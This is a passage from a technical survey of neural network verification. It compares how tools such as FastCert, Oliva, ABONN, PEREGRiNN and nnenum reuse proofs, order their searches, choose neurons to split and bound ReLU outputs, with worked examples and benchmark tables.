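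They tested templates on queries that let an attacker change a few pixels arbitrarily. Proving that no change to three pixels can change an image's class took up to 75,000 queries. One method always put a template at layers 2 and 3, while their tool, FastCert, chose the layers and number of templates after a trial. The next table shows some results for one query generator and one type of bounds, with speedups relative to using no templates. CIFAR-10 is a dataset of small colour photographs.

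| Network | Hits, fixed layers | Speedup | Hits, FastCert | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, trained to resist patches, large | 87.0% | 1.91 | 98.6% | 2.10 |
| Digits, ordinary training | 56.0% | 1.21 | 90.2% | 1.34 |
| Digits, trained on attacked images | 0.5% | 0.91 | 88.7% | 1.17 |
| Digits, convolutional | 68.4% | 1.08 | 72.0% | 1.06 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 58.5% | 1.01 | 84.5% | 1.08 |
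| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.0% | 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.99 |

Across all configurations, FastCert was 1.13 times as fast as the method with fixed layers. Where templates were useless, the fixed method slowed verification by 10.1 percent on average and FastCert by 1.6 percent. These gains are modest for a setting with tens of thousands of related queries, and they were measured on a verifier that calculates bounds without splitting. For branch-and-bound verifiers, *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) proposes carrying over learned conflicts instead.

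Reusing proofs between versions of a network is harder than between versions of a program. After a programmer edits one function, a tool can work out which paths the edit affects and explore only those. Das and colleagues note that a program edit typically affects a small part of the code, whereas updating a network changes weights in many layers. Every path may then have a new path condition, even though the control flow is identical. Reuse is more promising after small changes such as rounding the weights, and earlier work has transferred templates to networks approximated in this way.

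### Sparse and convolutional networks

After pruning, a neuron can still depend on many neurons in earlier layers. Suppose each neuron in a network with layers of 50 keeps only three incoming connections, which removes 94 percent of the weights. A sixth-layer neuron then depends on 3 neurons in the fifth layer, up to 9 in the fourth and 27 in the third, and possibly all 50 in each of the first two. The slice can still contain 139 of the 250 earlier neurons. Slicing removes much more if the property concerns a neuron near the input.

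Constraints separate more easily in early convolutional layers, since neurons with non-overlapping windows share no unknowns. But with 3 × 3 windows and a stride of 1, neighbouring windows overlap, and a chain of overlaps connects the whole image into one group. A tool can leave out the inequalities of stable neurons, because they hold for every allowed input. The remaining constraints form separate groups only if the unstable neurons are far enough apart. Even then, the final query about the output usually involves all the groups.

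A convolutional filter uses the same weights at every position, so it is a function that the network calls many times. Take two successive 3 × 3 layers with one channel each, on a 32 × 32 image. Each second-layer neuron depends on nine first-layer neurons and a 5 × 5 window of pixels, which fits in 784 positions. An exact summary has at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases and can be reused at all 784 positions. With 16 channels in the first layer, the second-layer neuron depends on 144 neurons, and the summary is far too long to write out. Neighbouring positions also share first-layer neurons, so a tool has to combine their cases consistently, which brings the path explosion back. Bounds are also hard to share because the allowed pixel values differ between positions.

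FastCert achieved speedups of just 1.00 to 1.08 times on convolutional networks, because it could use templates only at the linear layers near the end, where little work remains.

### A check before porting a heuristic

Two measurements on a small sample can show whether any of these heuristics is worth implementing for a particular network and set of inputs.

An analyst can measure sharing by running the network on a few dozen allowed inputs and recording the path condition for each. After collecting terms and leaving out stable neurons and inequalities without unknowns, the analyst counts how many unknowns each remaining inequality shares with the others and finds the largest group of inequalities connected by shared unknowns. In the postage program, no two constraints share an unknown, so every group has one member. In a collision avoidance network, nearly every inequality shares all five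 inputs and the largest group contains nearly all the inequalities, so constraint independence and path partitioning will gain nothing. For slicing, the analyst also counts the neurons that the bounds prove stable, since those are the ones a tool can remove.

One can measure reuse by storing the solver answers or summaries from a sample of queries and counting how often they answer the others. The sample has to be large enough for the estimated hit rate to stabilize. Das and colleagues found that their estimates varied substantially up to about 150 queries per image and stabilized at around 200, a tiny number compared with the 75,000 that followed. One can then compare the hit rate with the break-even formula. If templates add 10 percent to the time per query, a template at layer 2 of 7 saves time only if its hit rate is above 14 percent, and one at layer 6 only if it is above 70 percent.

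## Choosing what to explore first

A tool that can't reduce the number of paths can still choose which ones to explore first, and a good order may lead to a bug long before the search is complete. For a ReLU network, the tool can choose by estimating how close a set of inputs comes to violating the property. This is a better guide than code coverage, which helps little because a few inputs execute nearly all of the code. Path length and distance from a target can't rank the paths through a network.

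### How symbolic execution tools rank pending paths

During its search, a symbolic execution tool keeps a list of path prefixes that it could extend next. Baldoni and colleagues describe the usual ways to choose among them:

- Depth-first search completes one path before trying another and needs little memory.
- Breadth-first search extends all prefixes in parallel, which samples varied behaviour early but delays the end of any one path.
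- Random selection often favours parts of the program that the tool has explored less.
- Coverage-guided search prefers prefixes that are likely to reach code no earlier path has executed. KLEE, for example, gives each prefix a weight that depends on its distance from the nearest unexecuted instruction and on whether it has recently reached new code. It then draws a prefix at random according to these weights.

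Some tools use a fitness function, which measures how close a run came to taking a particular branch. If the branch requires a = c, the fitness is |a − c| for the values in that run, and the tool continues from the run with the smallest |a − c|. Baldoni and colleagues note that no known strategy is best for all programs.

Coverage is a sensible guide to which program paths to explore first because a faulty line can do harm only if it runs, and large programs contain a lot of code that few inputs reach.

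### Why coverage gives no direction in a network

Every input to a network runs every neuron's weighted sum and every ReLU test, so a single run executes all the code except one side of each if-statement. A few more runs usually execute most of the remaining sides. In the running example, x = −0.5 makes all three neurons inactive and x = 1.2 makes all three active. These two inputs execute both sides of every if-statement, so a coverage-guided search can't use coverage to choose among the three untried feasible patterns. If a side is still unexecuted after thousands of inputs, the neuron may be stable, in which case no allowed input can execute that side.

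Full coverage is also weak evidence that the network is correct. Suppose the property were c ≤ 0.4. The two inputs give outputs of 0 and 0.3, so both tests pass, but every x between 0.9 and 1.1 violates the property.

*DeepXplore* (2017) demonstrated the problem on real networks, where ten randomly chosen inputs executed every line of the Python code for each network tested. The paper proposed measuring neuron coverage instead, which never exceeded 34 percent for the same inputs. As *RobOT* (2021) explains, a test set covers a neuron if at least one test pushes the neuron's output above a chosen threshold. With a threshold of zero, the neuron must be active in at least one test. The 10,000 test images of the MNIST dataset covered between 57.7 and 83.6 percent of the neurons in three digit classifiers, so neuron coverage leaves more room for improvement than line coverage.

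Later work made the measure finer. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) reviews several variants. One divides each neuron's usual range of outputs into k sections and counts how many the tests reach. Another counts outputs outside the usual range.

All these measures track neurons individually or in small groups, so they show little about which activation patterns the tests have reached. With a threshold of zero, the single input x = 1.2 gives the running example full neuron coverage.

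### Whether neuron coverage tracks faults

Even a crude coverage measure could be a useful guide if test sets with higher coverage revealed more faults. Researchers have tested this in different ways, mostly with discouraging results.

*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) compared different models on their original test sets. Models with higher neuron coverage were slightly less robust, and on MNIST none of the other coverage measures correlated significantly with robustness. The coverage measures correlated with each other, so using several of them gives partly redundant information. Because the paper compared models, it doesn't show whether a test set with higher coverage is better at finding faults in a given model.

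*Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) compared test sets instead. One of its experiments used an image classifier and 200 test sets of 1,000 inputs each. For each set, it measured the share of inputs that an attack method had altered to cause misclassification (adversarial inputs). It also measured Sign-Sign Coverage, which is based on pairs of tests where a phase change in one neuron leads to a phase change in the next layer. Coverage fell as the adversarial share rose, with a rank correlation of −0.54, whereas it should have risen if it indicated an effective test set. Five simpler measures also showed no substantial positive correlation.

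Adversarial inputs are only one kind of fault, and test sets rarely contain many of them. For this reason, *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) instead correlated the coverage of selected test subsets with the number of faults they revealed. It tested neuron coverage, four of its variants and two measures of how much an input's activations differ from those in training. One of the latter two measures did not correlate significantly with faults for any dataset or model, and the paper concludes that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection.

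*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) repeated an earlier comparison between coverage-driven test generation and attacks that follow the network's gradient, the direction in which a small input change affects the output most. The gradient methods were again better at finding defects and at making the network more robust. But retraining a network on the inputs they produced did not repair the defects that coverage-driven methods had found, even when both were limited to the same general kind of change to an image. This supports the case for coverage, since coverage-driven tests may find defects that gradient methods miss.

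Defenders also argue that coverage measures how varied a test set is. *DeepXplore* examined which neurons are activated by inputs from different classes. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* evaluates coverage by functional diversity as well as defect detection, and presents it as an aid to understanding and debugging a network. This argument could justify using coverage to check whether a test set is too uniform, but it is a poor reason to order a verifier's search by coverage, because inputs can activate many new neurons without being any closer to violating the property.

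### What a better order can save

A search for a counterexample can stop as soon as it finds one, but a proof has to cover every case. Suppose a network has 338,600 feasible paths, the number Bak and colleagues counted for one query, and the tool checks them one at a time. If one path contains a counterexample, a random order takes about 169,300 checks on average, whereas a perfect order takes one. If 99 paths contain counterexamples, a random order takes about 3,400 checks on average. If none do, the tool has to check all 338,600 paths, whatever the order.

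Bak and colleagues compared depth-first and breadth-first search on 180 problems from the ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks, testing four properties on each of 45 networks. Their path enumeration tool keeps a list of the input sets it is still propagating through the network. At each step, it takes the set that has advanced furthest for depth-first search, or the one that has advanced least for breadth-first search.

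With a limit of ten minutes per problem, depth-first search solved about 120 problems, including all of the roughly 90 that breadth-first search solved. Most of the difference came from networks that violated the property, where depth-first search often reached a violating output quickly. Breadth-first search has to take all the sets through almost the entire network before it can check the first output. When the property held, the two searches took similar amounts of time.

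Bak and colleagues then sped up how the tool processes each path, without changing which paths it explores. The faster tool solved all 180 problems within ten minutes each. So on this benchmark, the choice of order accounted for about 30 additional problems, and faster processing for about 60 more.

### Why depth varies in branch and bound

Path enumeration fixes the phases of all N neurons. Branch and bound, which most current verifiers use, splits on a neuron only if the output bound is too loose to decide the property. Each node of its search tree is a subproblem with some phases fixed and the others open, so one node can represent many activation patterns. A node's depth is the number of splits that led to it.

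Take the property c ≤ 1 in the running example. From the ranges of a and b alone, c could be as high as 2.5, so the verifier has to split. Suppose it splits on a first:

1. If a is inactive, c is 0. The property holds, and this branch ends at depth 1.
2. If a is active, c could still be as high as 2.5, so the verifier splits on b.
3. If a is active and b inactive, x is at most 1 and c at most 0.5. This branch ends at depth 2.
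4. If both are active, the pre-activation of c is 1.5 − x, where x is greater than 1, so c is again at most 0.5. This branch also ends at depth 2.

The search ends with three subproblems at depths 1, 2 and 2, which together cover all eight candidate patterns without the verifier ever splitting on c. Depth in this tree is therefore informative, unlike path length in the network program. A verifier has to approximate the open neurons, so its bounds tend to be more accurate when more phases are fixed. This makes an apparent violation of the property more likely to be real in a deep subproblem.

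### Searching where the bound is worst

ABONN and Oliva, two verifiers from 2025, use this observation to look for counterexamples. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues present ABONN in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, and Zhang, Bandara and colleagues present Oliva in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*. Both papers criticize ordinary branch and bound for processing subproblems in the order it creates them, which amounts to breadth-first search.

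For each subproblem, the underlying verifier computes a number p, a lower bound on the margin by which the property holds. If p is positive, the subproblem is finished. If p is negative, the verifier also proposes an input that might be a counterexample, and running the network on it shows whether it is. If it is not, the subproblem gets the score

λ · d/N + (1 − λ) · p/p_min

where d is its depth, N is the number of ReLUs, p_min is the most negative bound, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. Both tools use λ = 0.5 by default. A high score marks a subproblem that seems more likely to contain a counterexample. The second term works like a fitness function for programs, except that it measures how close a whole set of inputs might come to a violation, not how close one run came.

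In practice, the second term usually dominates. In a network with 512 ReLUs, ten more levels of depth add less than 0.01 to the score. If p_min is −2.5, a subproblem with a bound of −2.0 gets 0.4 from the second term and one with a bound of −1.9 gets 0.38, so the subproblem with the lower bound ranks higher even if the other is ten levels deeper.

Always following the highest score can be a mistake because the bounds are only approximate. ABONN therefore uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from game-playing programs. Starting at the root, it repeatedly adds a bonus to each child's score and moves to the child with the higher total. The score of a split node is the highest score found below it, and the bonus is larger for parts of the tree with fewer nodes.

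Oliva has two versions. The greedy version always moves to the child with the higher score. The other is based on simulated annealing, an optimization method that makes many random choices at first and fewer later. If two children's scores differ by 0.1, this version chooses between them by coin toss about 90 percent of the time at the start and less than 0.01 percent of the time after 460 steps.

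### What ABONN and Oliva gain

Zhang and colleagues tested Oliva on 690 robustness problems with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. They compared it with a baseline that uses the same bounds and rule for choosing neurons but processes subproblems in the order they were created. They chose the size of the allowed image changes so that the baseline would have to split at least once. The next table shows how many problems each tool solved.

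| Network | Problems | Baseline | α,β-CROWN | Oliva, greedy | Oliva, annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2 layers | 100 | 96 | 87 | 95 | 99 |
| Digits, 4 layers | 78 | 65 | 44 | 67 | 53 |
| CIFAR-10, base | 173 | 42 | 58 | 154 | 159 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 143 | 33 | 55 | 92 | 87 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 196 | 40 | 63 | 131 | 112 |

The order made little difference on the digit networks but a large difference on the photograph networks. Oliva was up to 25 times as fast as the baseline on digits and up to 80 times as fast on photographs, but the median speedup was about 2.2 times. The largest speedups occurred where the baseline ran for about 1,000 seconds, so they partly reflect the time limit. In the worst case, the greedy version took about 50 times as long as the baseline.

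The comparison with the baseline is more informative than the one with α,β-CROWN, because the baseline differs only in the order of exploration. Zhang and colleagues ran the experiments on an eight-core processor, whereas α,β-CROWN is designed for graphics processors.

As expected, the gains came from problems with a counterexample. Among those that both tools solved, the median speedup was about 2.5 to 3 times on the base and deep photograph networks. When the property held, Oliva took about as long as the baseline, so calculating the scores adds little time.

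A test of different values of λ suggests that much of the gain comes from abandoning breadth-first order. On 25 problems for the wide network, the average speedup was between 3.39 and 4.69 for all values from 0 to 1, and was highest at 0.5. At λ = 1, the score no longer depends on the bound, and the greedy version essentially becomes depth-first search. Depth-first search would therefore be a stronger baseline than breadth-first search for future methods of this kind.

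Fukuda and colleagues obtained similar results for ABONN on 552 problems. ABONN solved 248 problems on the three photograph networks, compared with 76 for a breadth-first baseline, but slightly fewer than the baseline on the digit networks. The largest speedups were 15.2 times on digits and 24.7 times on photographs.

ABONN was also faster on some problems where the property held, which surprised Fukuda and colleagues. They suggest that visiting subproblems in the new order led to better choices of neurons to split. But the splitting rule they define depends only on the phases already fixed in a subproblem, so the order of visits should not affect it. They leave the question to future work. Unless the order somehow affects which neurons are split, changing it cannot make a complete proof much shorter.

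### Choosing which neuron to split

The choice of neuron to split can shorten a proof because it changes the tree. A branch-and-bound verifier can split on any neuron at any time because it treats each neuron's output as a separate unknown and links these unknowns by linear inequalities. For example, it can require c to be active before deciding the phases of a and b. Forward execution of a program must compute the values in a test before evaluating it, so it reaches a fifth-layer neuron only after settling every earlier neuron that feeds into it.

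For the property c ≤ 1, the best first split in the running example is b. If b is inactive, x is at most 1 and c at most 0.5. If b is active, a must be active too, and c is again at most 0.5. The proof therefore needs two subproblems. It would need three if the verifier started with a or c, and symbolic execution has five paths. Venus2, following its dependency rule, would split on a first. The best choice depends on the property as well as on the dependencies between neurons.

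#### Splitting the earliest layer first

Khedr, Ferlez and Shoukry (2020) deliberately give up part of this freedom in *PEREGRiNN*. Their verifier always splits in the earliest layer that still has undecided neurons, much as forward execution would. An early version of the paper gives a geometric reason. Once the phases of all earlier layers are fixed, the boundary of each neuron in the next layer is a flat hyperplane instead of a bent one. The formula for hyperplanes in general position then limits how many combinations of phases can occur in that layer.

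This argument is strongest when a layer has many more neurons than the network has inputs. The networks in the final experiments have 784 inputs and layers of 256 neurons, so the formula rules out no combinations over the whole input space. Another reason, given in the final version, is that fixing phases from the input onwards helps the verifier calculate bounds for later layers.

PEREGRiNN chooses which neuron in a layer to split on by solving a relaxed problem, where each neuron's output may be larger than the ReLU would allow. The solver penalizes slack, the difference between a neuron's output and its pre-activation. PEREGRiNN then splits on the neuron with the largest slack among those whose output matches neither phase. It weights the slacks so that they concentrate in the earliest undecided layer, where the next split will take place.

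PEREGRiNN solved 206 of 300 robustness problems for digit networks, with a limit of 300 seconds per problem. nnenum, which Bak and colleagues developed from path enumeration, solved 172, Venus solved 159 and Marabou solved 125. Choosing the neuron with the largest slack worked better than choosing the one with the smallest slack or choosing at random. Reversing the weights, so that slack accumulated in later layers, made the verifier slower. The experiments don't show how much PEREGRiNN's layer-first rule contributes, because Khedr and colleagues did not test the same verifier without it.

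#### Learning which neuron to split

Swisa and Katz (2025), in *Learning to Split*, train a neural network to choose which undecided neuron to split and which of its phases to explore first. They observe that people often verify many related properties of one network, so experience from earlier queries could help with later ones. For each undecided neuron, the trained network receives the neuron's current bounds and the scores that existing rules would give it. These rules include polarity, which favours neurons whose lower and upper bounds are about equally far from zero, and BaBSR, which estimates how much a split would tighten the bounds.

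Training begins by imitating the existing rules and continues by trial and error. When the verifier finishes the part of the tree below a split, the choice receives the penalty

(number of splits made) / (2ᵏ − 1)

where k is the number of neurons that were undecided before the split. This compares the actual search with the largest one possible. But with 100 undecided neurons, even a million splits would give a penalty of about 10⁻²⁴, hardly different from the penalty for ten splits. The penalties can therefore distinguish good choices from bad ones only when few neurons are left, and imitation may account for much of what the network learned about earlier splits.

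Swisa and Katz built the method into Marabou and trained it on about 5 percent of the queries in each of two ACAS Xu benchmarks. The table shows results on the remaining queries, each with a one-hour limit. Pseudo-impact, the third existing rule in the comparison, favours neurons whose earlier splits had a large effect.

| Rule | Safety: violated | Safety: proved | Safety: average time (s) | Robustness: violated | Robustness: proved | Robustness: average time (s) |
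|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 42 | 105 | 693 | 253 | 2,595 | 328 |
| Polarity | 40 | 103 | 771 | 252 | 2,574 | 349 |
| BaBSR | 41 | 104 | 776 | 244 | 2,550 | 377 |
| Pseudo-impact | 23 | 84 | 1,347 | 88 | 2,319 | 750 |

The learned rule reduced the average time by between 5.88 and 56.20 percent, with the largest reduction relative to pseudo-impact, the weakest rule. Relative to polarity, it reduced the time by about 10 percent on the safety properties and 6 percent on robustness. All four rules used pseudo-impact for the first three splits, so the experiment doesn't compare them on the choices that affect the largest parts of the tree.

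The difference between the weakest and strongest rules matters more here than the gain from learning. Using the learned rule proved 21 more of the safety properties than using pseudo-impact, whereas Oliva's better order hardly helped with proofs. The results do not show whether layer-first or learned splitting is better, because the two papers used different networks and underlying verifiers.

### Negating a branch and crossing a boundary

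Concolic testing, a form of symbolic execution, explores a program through a series of concrete runs. The tool runs the program on an ordinary input and records the path condition. It then negates one constraint in that condition, keeps the constraints before it and drops the ones after it. A solver finds an input that satisfies the new condition, and the tool uses that input for the next run. Some tools choose which constraint to negate in depth-first order.

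In the running example, x = 0.8 gives the pattern 101, with the phases in the order a, b, c. Keeping "a active" and negating the constraint for b gives x > 0 and x > 1. If the solver returns x = 1.2, the new pattern is 111 and only b has changed phase. If it returns x = 2, the pattern is 110 and c has changed as well. The tool controls the phases up to and including the negated one, but the later ones depend on which solution the solver finds.

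Another way to reach a new pattern is to cross the boundary between two activation regions. As x increases from 0.8, it crosses the boundary of b at x = 1 and enters the region of 111. Neuron c keeps its phase because its old pre-activation, x − 0.5, and its new one, 1.5 − x, both equal 0.5 at the boundary.

In larger networks, too, crossing a boundary at a typical point changes the phase of exactly one neuron, whatever its layer. Only that neuron's pre-activation is exactly zero at the boundary. The other pre-activations are nonzero, and because they vary continuously with the input, they keep their signs for at least a short distance beyond it.

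A ReLU's two branches both give zero at the point where they meet, but programs often lack this continuity. In the postage program, a parcel of weight 20 costs 4 and a slightly heavier one costs 9, so crossing that boundary can also change the outcome of any later test on the total.

In *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks*, Xu, Vaughan and colleagues (2021) explore a network region by region by crossing the boundaries between regions. For a network with one hidden layer, their method finds a region's neighbours by reversing one of its inequalities at a time and using a linear program to check whether the new set has a solution. In an example with two inputs and 20 neurons, only four of the 20 boundaries border the starting region, so it has four neighbours. The method visits these, then their neighbours, and so on, until it has covered all 91 regions in the chosen square.

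In a deeper network, reversing one inequality describes the neighbouring region correctly only if the neuron is in the last hidden layer, because an earlier neuron's phase affects the later inequalities. Xu and colleagues therefore count two regions as neighbours at a given layer only if the phases in all earlier layers are the same. Their method moves between the regions of the first layer and, within each, between the smaller regions that the next layer creates. A tool can instead change one phase in any layer and recalculate the later inequalities. It doesn't have to search for the other neurons' phases, because they stay the same just across the boundary.

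This kind of exploration can start at a particular image and stop at any time, so it suits a search for counterexamples near that image. It still has to visit every region in an input set to cover the whole set, and each visit may require solving a linear program for every unstable neuron.

The rule that only one phase changes has exceptions when boundaries coincide. For example, two neurons with pre-activations y and −y both change phase at y = 0. Changing only one phase gives a pattern that occurs, if at all, only on the line y = 0, so a tool that discards such patterns must change both phases at once to reach the other side.

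## Ruling out many patterns at once

Exploring patterns in a good order can find a counterexample sooner, but if the property holds, the tool still has to cover every feasible pattern. It can finish sooner only by ruling out many patterns in one step. Symbolic execution does this by checking path prefixes, and the same check works on networks almost unchanged. Network verifiers add quickly computed bounds on individual neurons, bounds on the output that can be computed without fixing most phases, and clauses learned from cases without a counterexample. These techniques suit networks because phases constrain each other and because a ReLU's output doesn't jump when its phase changes.

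### Checking prefixes early

If the phases in a path prefix contradict each other, every pattern that begins with that prefix is infeasible. One solver query can therefore remove 2ᵏ candidates when k neurons remain. In the running example, a tool that finds that no input makes neuron a inactive and neuron b active can skip 010 and 011.

Böing and colleagues measured the effect on a network with 19 ReLUs, which has 2¹⁹ = 524,288 candidate patterns. They also used a network with 38 ReLUs to compare enumeration with two general-purpose solvers, MathSAT and Z3, which received the network and the property as a single formula.

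| Network | Task | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 19 ReLUs | List all paths, then check them | unfinished after 5 days |
| 19 ReLUs | Check after each layer | 5 hours |
| 19 ReLUs | Check after each layer, in parallel | 50 minutes |
| 38 ReLUs | Find all feasible paths, in parallel | 15 hours |
| 38 ReLUs | Check one property on those paths | 5 minutes 25 seconds |
| 38 ReLUs | Check the property with MathSAT | 43 minutes |
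| 38 ReLUs | Check the property with Z3 | 5.9 days |

About 1 percent of the patterns in the tests were feasible, so a tool that lists every pattern before checking feasibility spends most of its queries on infeasible ones. That percentage can hardly apply to the larger network, because 1 percent of 2³⁸ is 2.7 billion patterns, and finding them all in 15 hours would have meant a rate of 50,000 per second.

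Enumeration is most useful when there are many properties to check, because the list of feasible paths does not depend on the property. If every property took as long as this one, enumeration would take less total time than MathSAT from the 24th property onward. It was already faster than Z3 on the first. The list can also be reused for any subset of the inputs because it still contains every feasible path, though some of the listed paths may be infeasible there. However, the network was very small, with only 38 ReLUs, and a dedicated network verifier would have been a stronger baseline than either solver.

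Every check is a solver query, so checking early can add queries. On the running example, a tool needs 8 queries if it checks only complete patterns, 10 if it checks after each layer and 12 if it checks after each neuron. Early checks increase the total here because only three of the eight candidates are infeasible. Böing and colleagues found that checking after each layer gave the best balance between running time and opportunities for parallel work.

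That choice is practical only when layers are narrow. With 50 neurons in a layer, a tool would have to try 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁵, for every feasible prefix. Checking after each neuron avoids this. Any input that follows a feasible prefix also follows a complete path, so there are never more feasible prefixes of a given length than feasible paths. With N neurons and P feasible paths, the tool therefore needs at most 2NP queries. For property 9 of the collision avoidance networks, with 300 neurons and 338,600 paths, the limit is about 200 million queries, which is manageable only if most queries take very little time.

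### Settling phases without a solver

The path enumeration tool by Bak and colleagues has to decide at each neuron whether the pre-activation can be positive, negative or both on the current set of inputs. The simplest way is to solve two linear programs, one for each sign, but much of the tool's speed comes from avoiding them.

One filter keeps a concrete input with each set. This input shows that one of the two signs is possible, so the tool needs a solver only to check the other. A query cache reuses stored solutions in a similar way.

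A second filter can settle the phase with no linear program at all. It encloses the current set in a zonotope, which is the set of all points

c + α₁g₁ + … + αₚgₚ

where c is a fixed centre, g₁ to gₚ are fixed vectors and each α lies between −1 and 1. To find the largest value of a linear function v on this set, one takes v·c and adds the absolute values of v·g₁, …, v·gₚ. The collision avoidance networks have five inputs, so p is 5 and the calculation is very quick. Multiplying by a layer's weights turns a zonotope into another zonotope, with no loss of accuracy.

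Splitting on a neuron cuts the set in two, and the pieces are generally not zonotopes. The tool can keep the uncut zonotope, which is larger than necessary but still encloses both pieces, so a pre-activation that is negative throughout the zonotope is also negative on each piece. But the uncut zonotope may be too large to help. On the side of the running example where a is inactive, it would still contain every x from −1 to 3, so x − 1 would range from −2 to 2 and b could be active or inactive. Bak and colleagues therefore shrink the ranges of the α's after each split. Here, that limits x to values from −1 to 0, so x − 1 ranges from −2 to −1 and the filter can mark b as inactive without a solver.

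The next table gives running times in seconds for two problems on network 1-1, with a 600-second limit. Each row adds to the one before.

| Method | Property 1 | Property 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Test each sign separately | over 600 | 526 |
| Calculate minimum and maximum instead | 399 | 232 |
| Carry a concrete input | 166 | 116 |
| Add a zonotope | 159 | 80 |
| Calculate bounds for a whole layer at once | 129 | 58 |
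| Shrink the zonotope after splits | 50 | 58 |
| Use 12 threads | 10 | 12 |

Calculating bounds for a whole layer at once helps because a neuron that is stable before a split stays stable in both halves. A rough method of shrinking the zonotope, which uses only the newest constraint, worked better than an exact one that solves ten linear programs each time. The exact method took 103 seconds on property 3.

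The concrete input and the zonotope raised the number of problems solved within ten minutes from about 120 to about 145. With all the single-threaded improvements, the tool solved 166, and adding parallel threads let it solve the last 14.

None of this reduces the number of paths, so enumerating them can be slow even when a property is easy to prove. Property 1, for example, requires one output to stay below 1500, and on network 1-1 that output is always below 1. The verifier Neurify proved the property there with coarse bounds in 0.1 seconds, while path enumeration took 10 seconds to visit every path. But a method that used coarse bounds alone, enclosing all outputs in a single set without any splits, solved only 68 of the benchmark's 180 problems.

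### Bounding the output with phases left open

Branch and bound combines coarse bounds with splitting. The number of splits it needs depends on how it approximates neurons not yet fixed as active or inactive.

Suppose we want to prove that c is at most 0.8 in the running example. The true maximum is 0.5, at x = 1. Interval arithmetic gives only c ≤ 2.5, because it ignores that a is 3 only at x = 3, where b is 2.

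The triangle relaxation keeps part of that connection. If a ReLU's pre-activation s lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u, its output z satisfies

- z ≥ 0
- z ≥ s
- z ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l).

These three lines enclose a triangle around the bent graph of the ReLU. For a, the upper line is 0.75(x + 1). For b, we need the lower lines, b ≥ 0 and b ≥ x − 1, because b enters c with a negative weight. The largest value of a − 2b − 0.5 under these constraints is 1.0, at x = 1. This bound proves the property c ≤ 1 from earlier sections without any split, but it is too loose to prove c ≤ 0.8.

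Splitting on b finishes the proof:

1. If b is inactive, x is at most 1. The verifier recalculates the range of a's pre-activation, which is now −1 to 1, so the upper line for a becomes 0.5(x + 1). This is at most 1, and c is at most 0.5.
2. If b is active, so is a, and c is again at most 0.5.

Recalculating the range is essential in the first subproblem, because with the old upper line, a could still be as large as 1.5 at x = 1, and the bound on c would stay at 1.0. Splitting on a would also have given a proof with two subproblems, because the relaxation's lower lines for b are exact. With interval bounds, that split leaves one subproblem undecided, so the best neuron to split can depend on the relaxation.

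Solving a linear program for every bound takes too long on large networks. Many verifiers therefore use a single lower line, z ≥ αs, with a slope α between 0 and 1, and substitute one layer into the next until only the network's inputs remain. In the running example this gives

a − 2b − 0.5 ≤ (0.75 − 2α)x + 0.25 + 2α

where α is the slope for b. The right-hand side reaches 2.5 if α is 0 and 3.5 if α is 1. At α = 0.375, x drops out and the bound is 1.0, the same as with linear programming. α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes on a graphics processor. The β in its name refers to multipliers that take the split constraints into account, as Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*.

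### Why continuity helps

A ReLU's two branches agree at zero, so an approximation that covers both need not be far from either. The triangle is tallest at s = 0, where its height, u|l|/(u + |l|), is less than both u and |l|. A pre-activation between −0.01 and 3 therefore causes an error of at most 0.01, even though both phases are possible. The height is also at most a quarter of the range's width, so it goes to zero as the width does.

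In the postage program, the price jumps from 4 to 9 at a weight of 20. If the weight lies between 19.9 and 20.1, any convex set that covers both branches includes prices about 5 apart near the boundary, and narrowing the range of weights doesn't reduce that gap. An analysis usually has to consider the two cases of such a branch separately. Merging the two cases loses much less precision in a network.

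Small errors can still prevent a proof if the property holds with no margin. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, give the example of a network that computes the larger of two inputs x and y as

ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x)

with both inputs between 0 and 1. The task is to prove that the output never exceeds 1. Intervals give an upper bound of 2, and a linear relaxation gives 1.5. Suppose a verifier repeatedly halves the range of x and keeps the half next to 1. After n halvings, the bound there is 1 + 1/(2ⁿ + 1), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. For an output limit of 1.01, seven halvings would be enough.

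Splitting on the phase of the second neuron is enough to answer the original question. The output is x + (y − x) = y if the neuron is active and x if it is inactive, and neither value exceeds 1.

Hjort and Rezine's tool, DCut, cuts the input set along such boundaries. They compared it on the collision avoidance networks with ReluVal, which instead halves one input's range. DCut needed fewer subproblems in 93.5 percent of cases, and in one case it needed 64 instead of 33,000. But it was faster in only 11.6 percent of cases, because it solves linear programs to calculate the new input ranges. A large drop in the number of subproblems is therefore weak evidence for a technique unless the running time also falls.

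### Turning a finished case into a clause

When branch and bound shows that a subproblem contains no counterexample, it normally does not record the reason. Solvers for propositional logic record the reason as a conflict clause, a statement that a certain combination of decisions cannot occur in any solution. In network verification, the decisions are ReLU phases and a solution is a counterexample.

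Suppose a verifier is proving c ≤ 0.8 and finds no counterexample after fixing a as active and b as inactive. It could record the clause "a is inactive or b is active", but this wouldn't help in the rest of the same search, because every remaining subproblem already satisfies the clause. Zhou and colleagues point out that this happens with every clause built from all the splits leading to a subproblem.

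A clause is useful in the same search tree only if it leaves out some of the splits. In the example, b's phase alone is enough to rule out a counterexample, so the clause can be shortened to "b is active in every counterexample". No input makes a inactive and b active, so the shortened clause completes the search of the half where a is inactive.

#### Reading the clause from a proof

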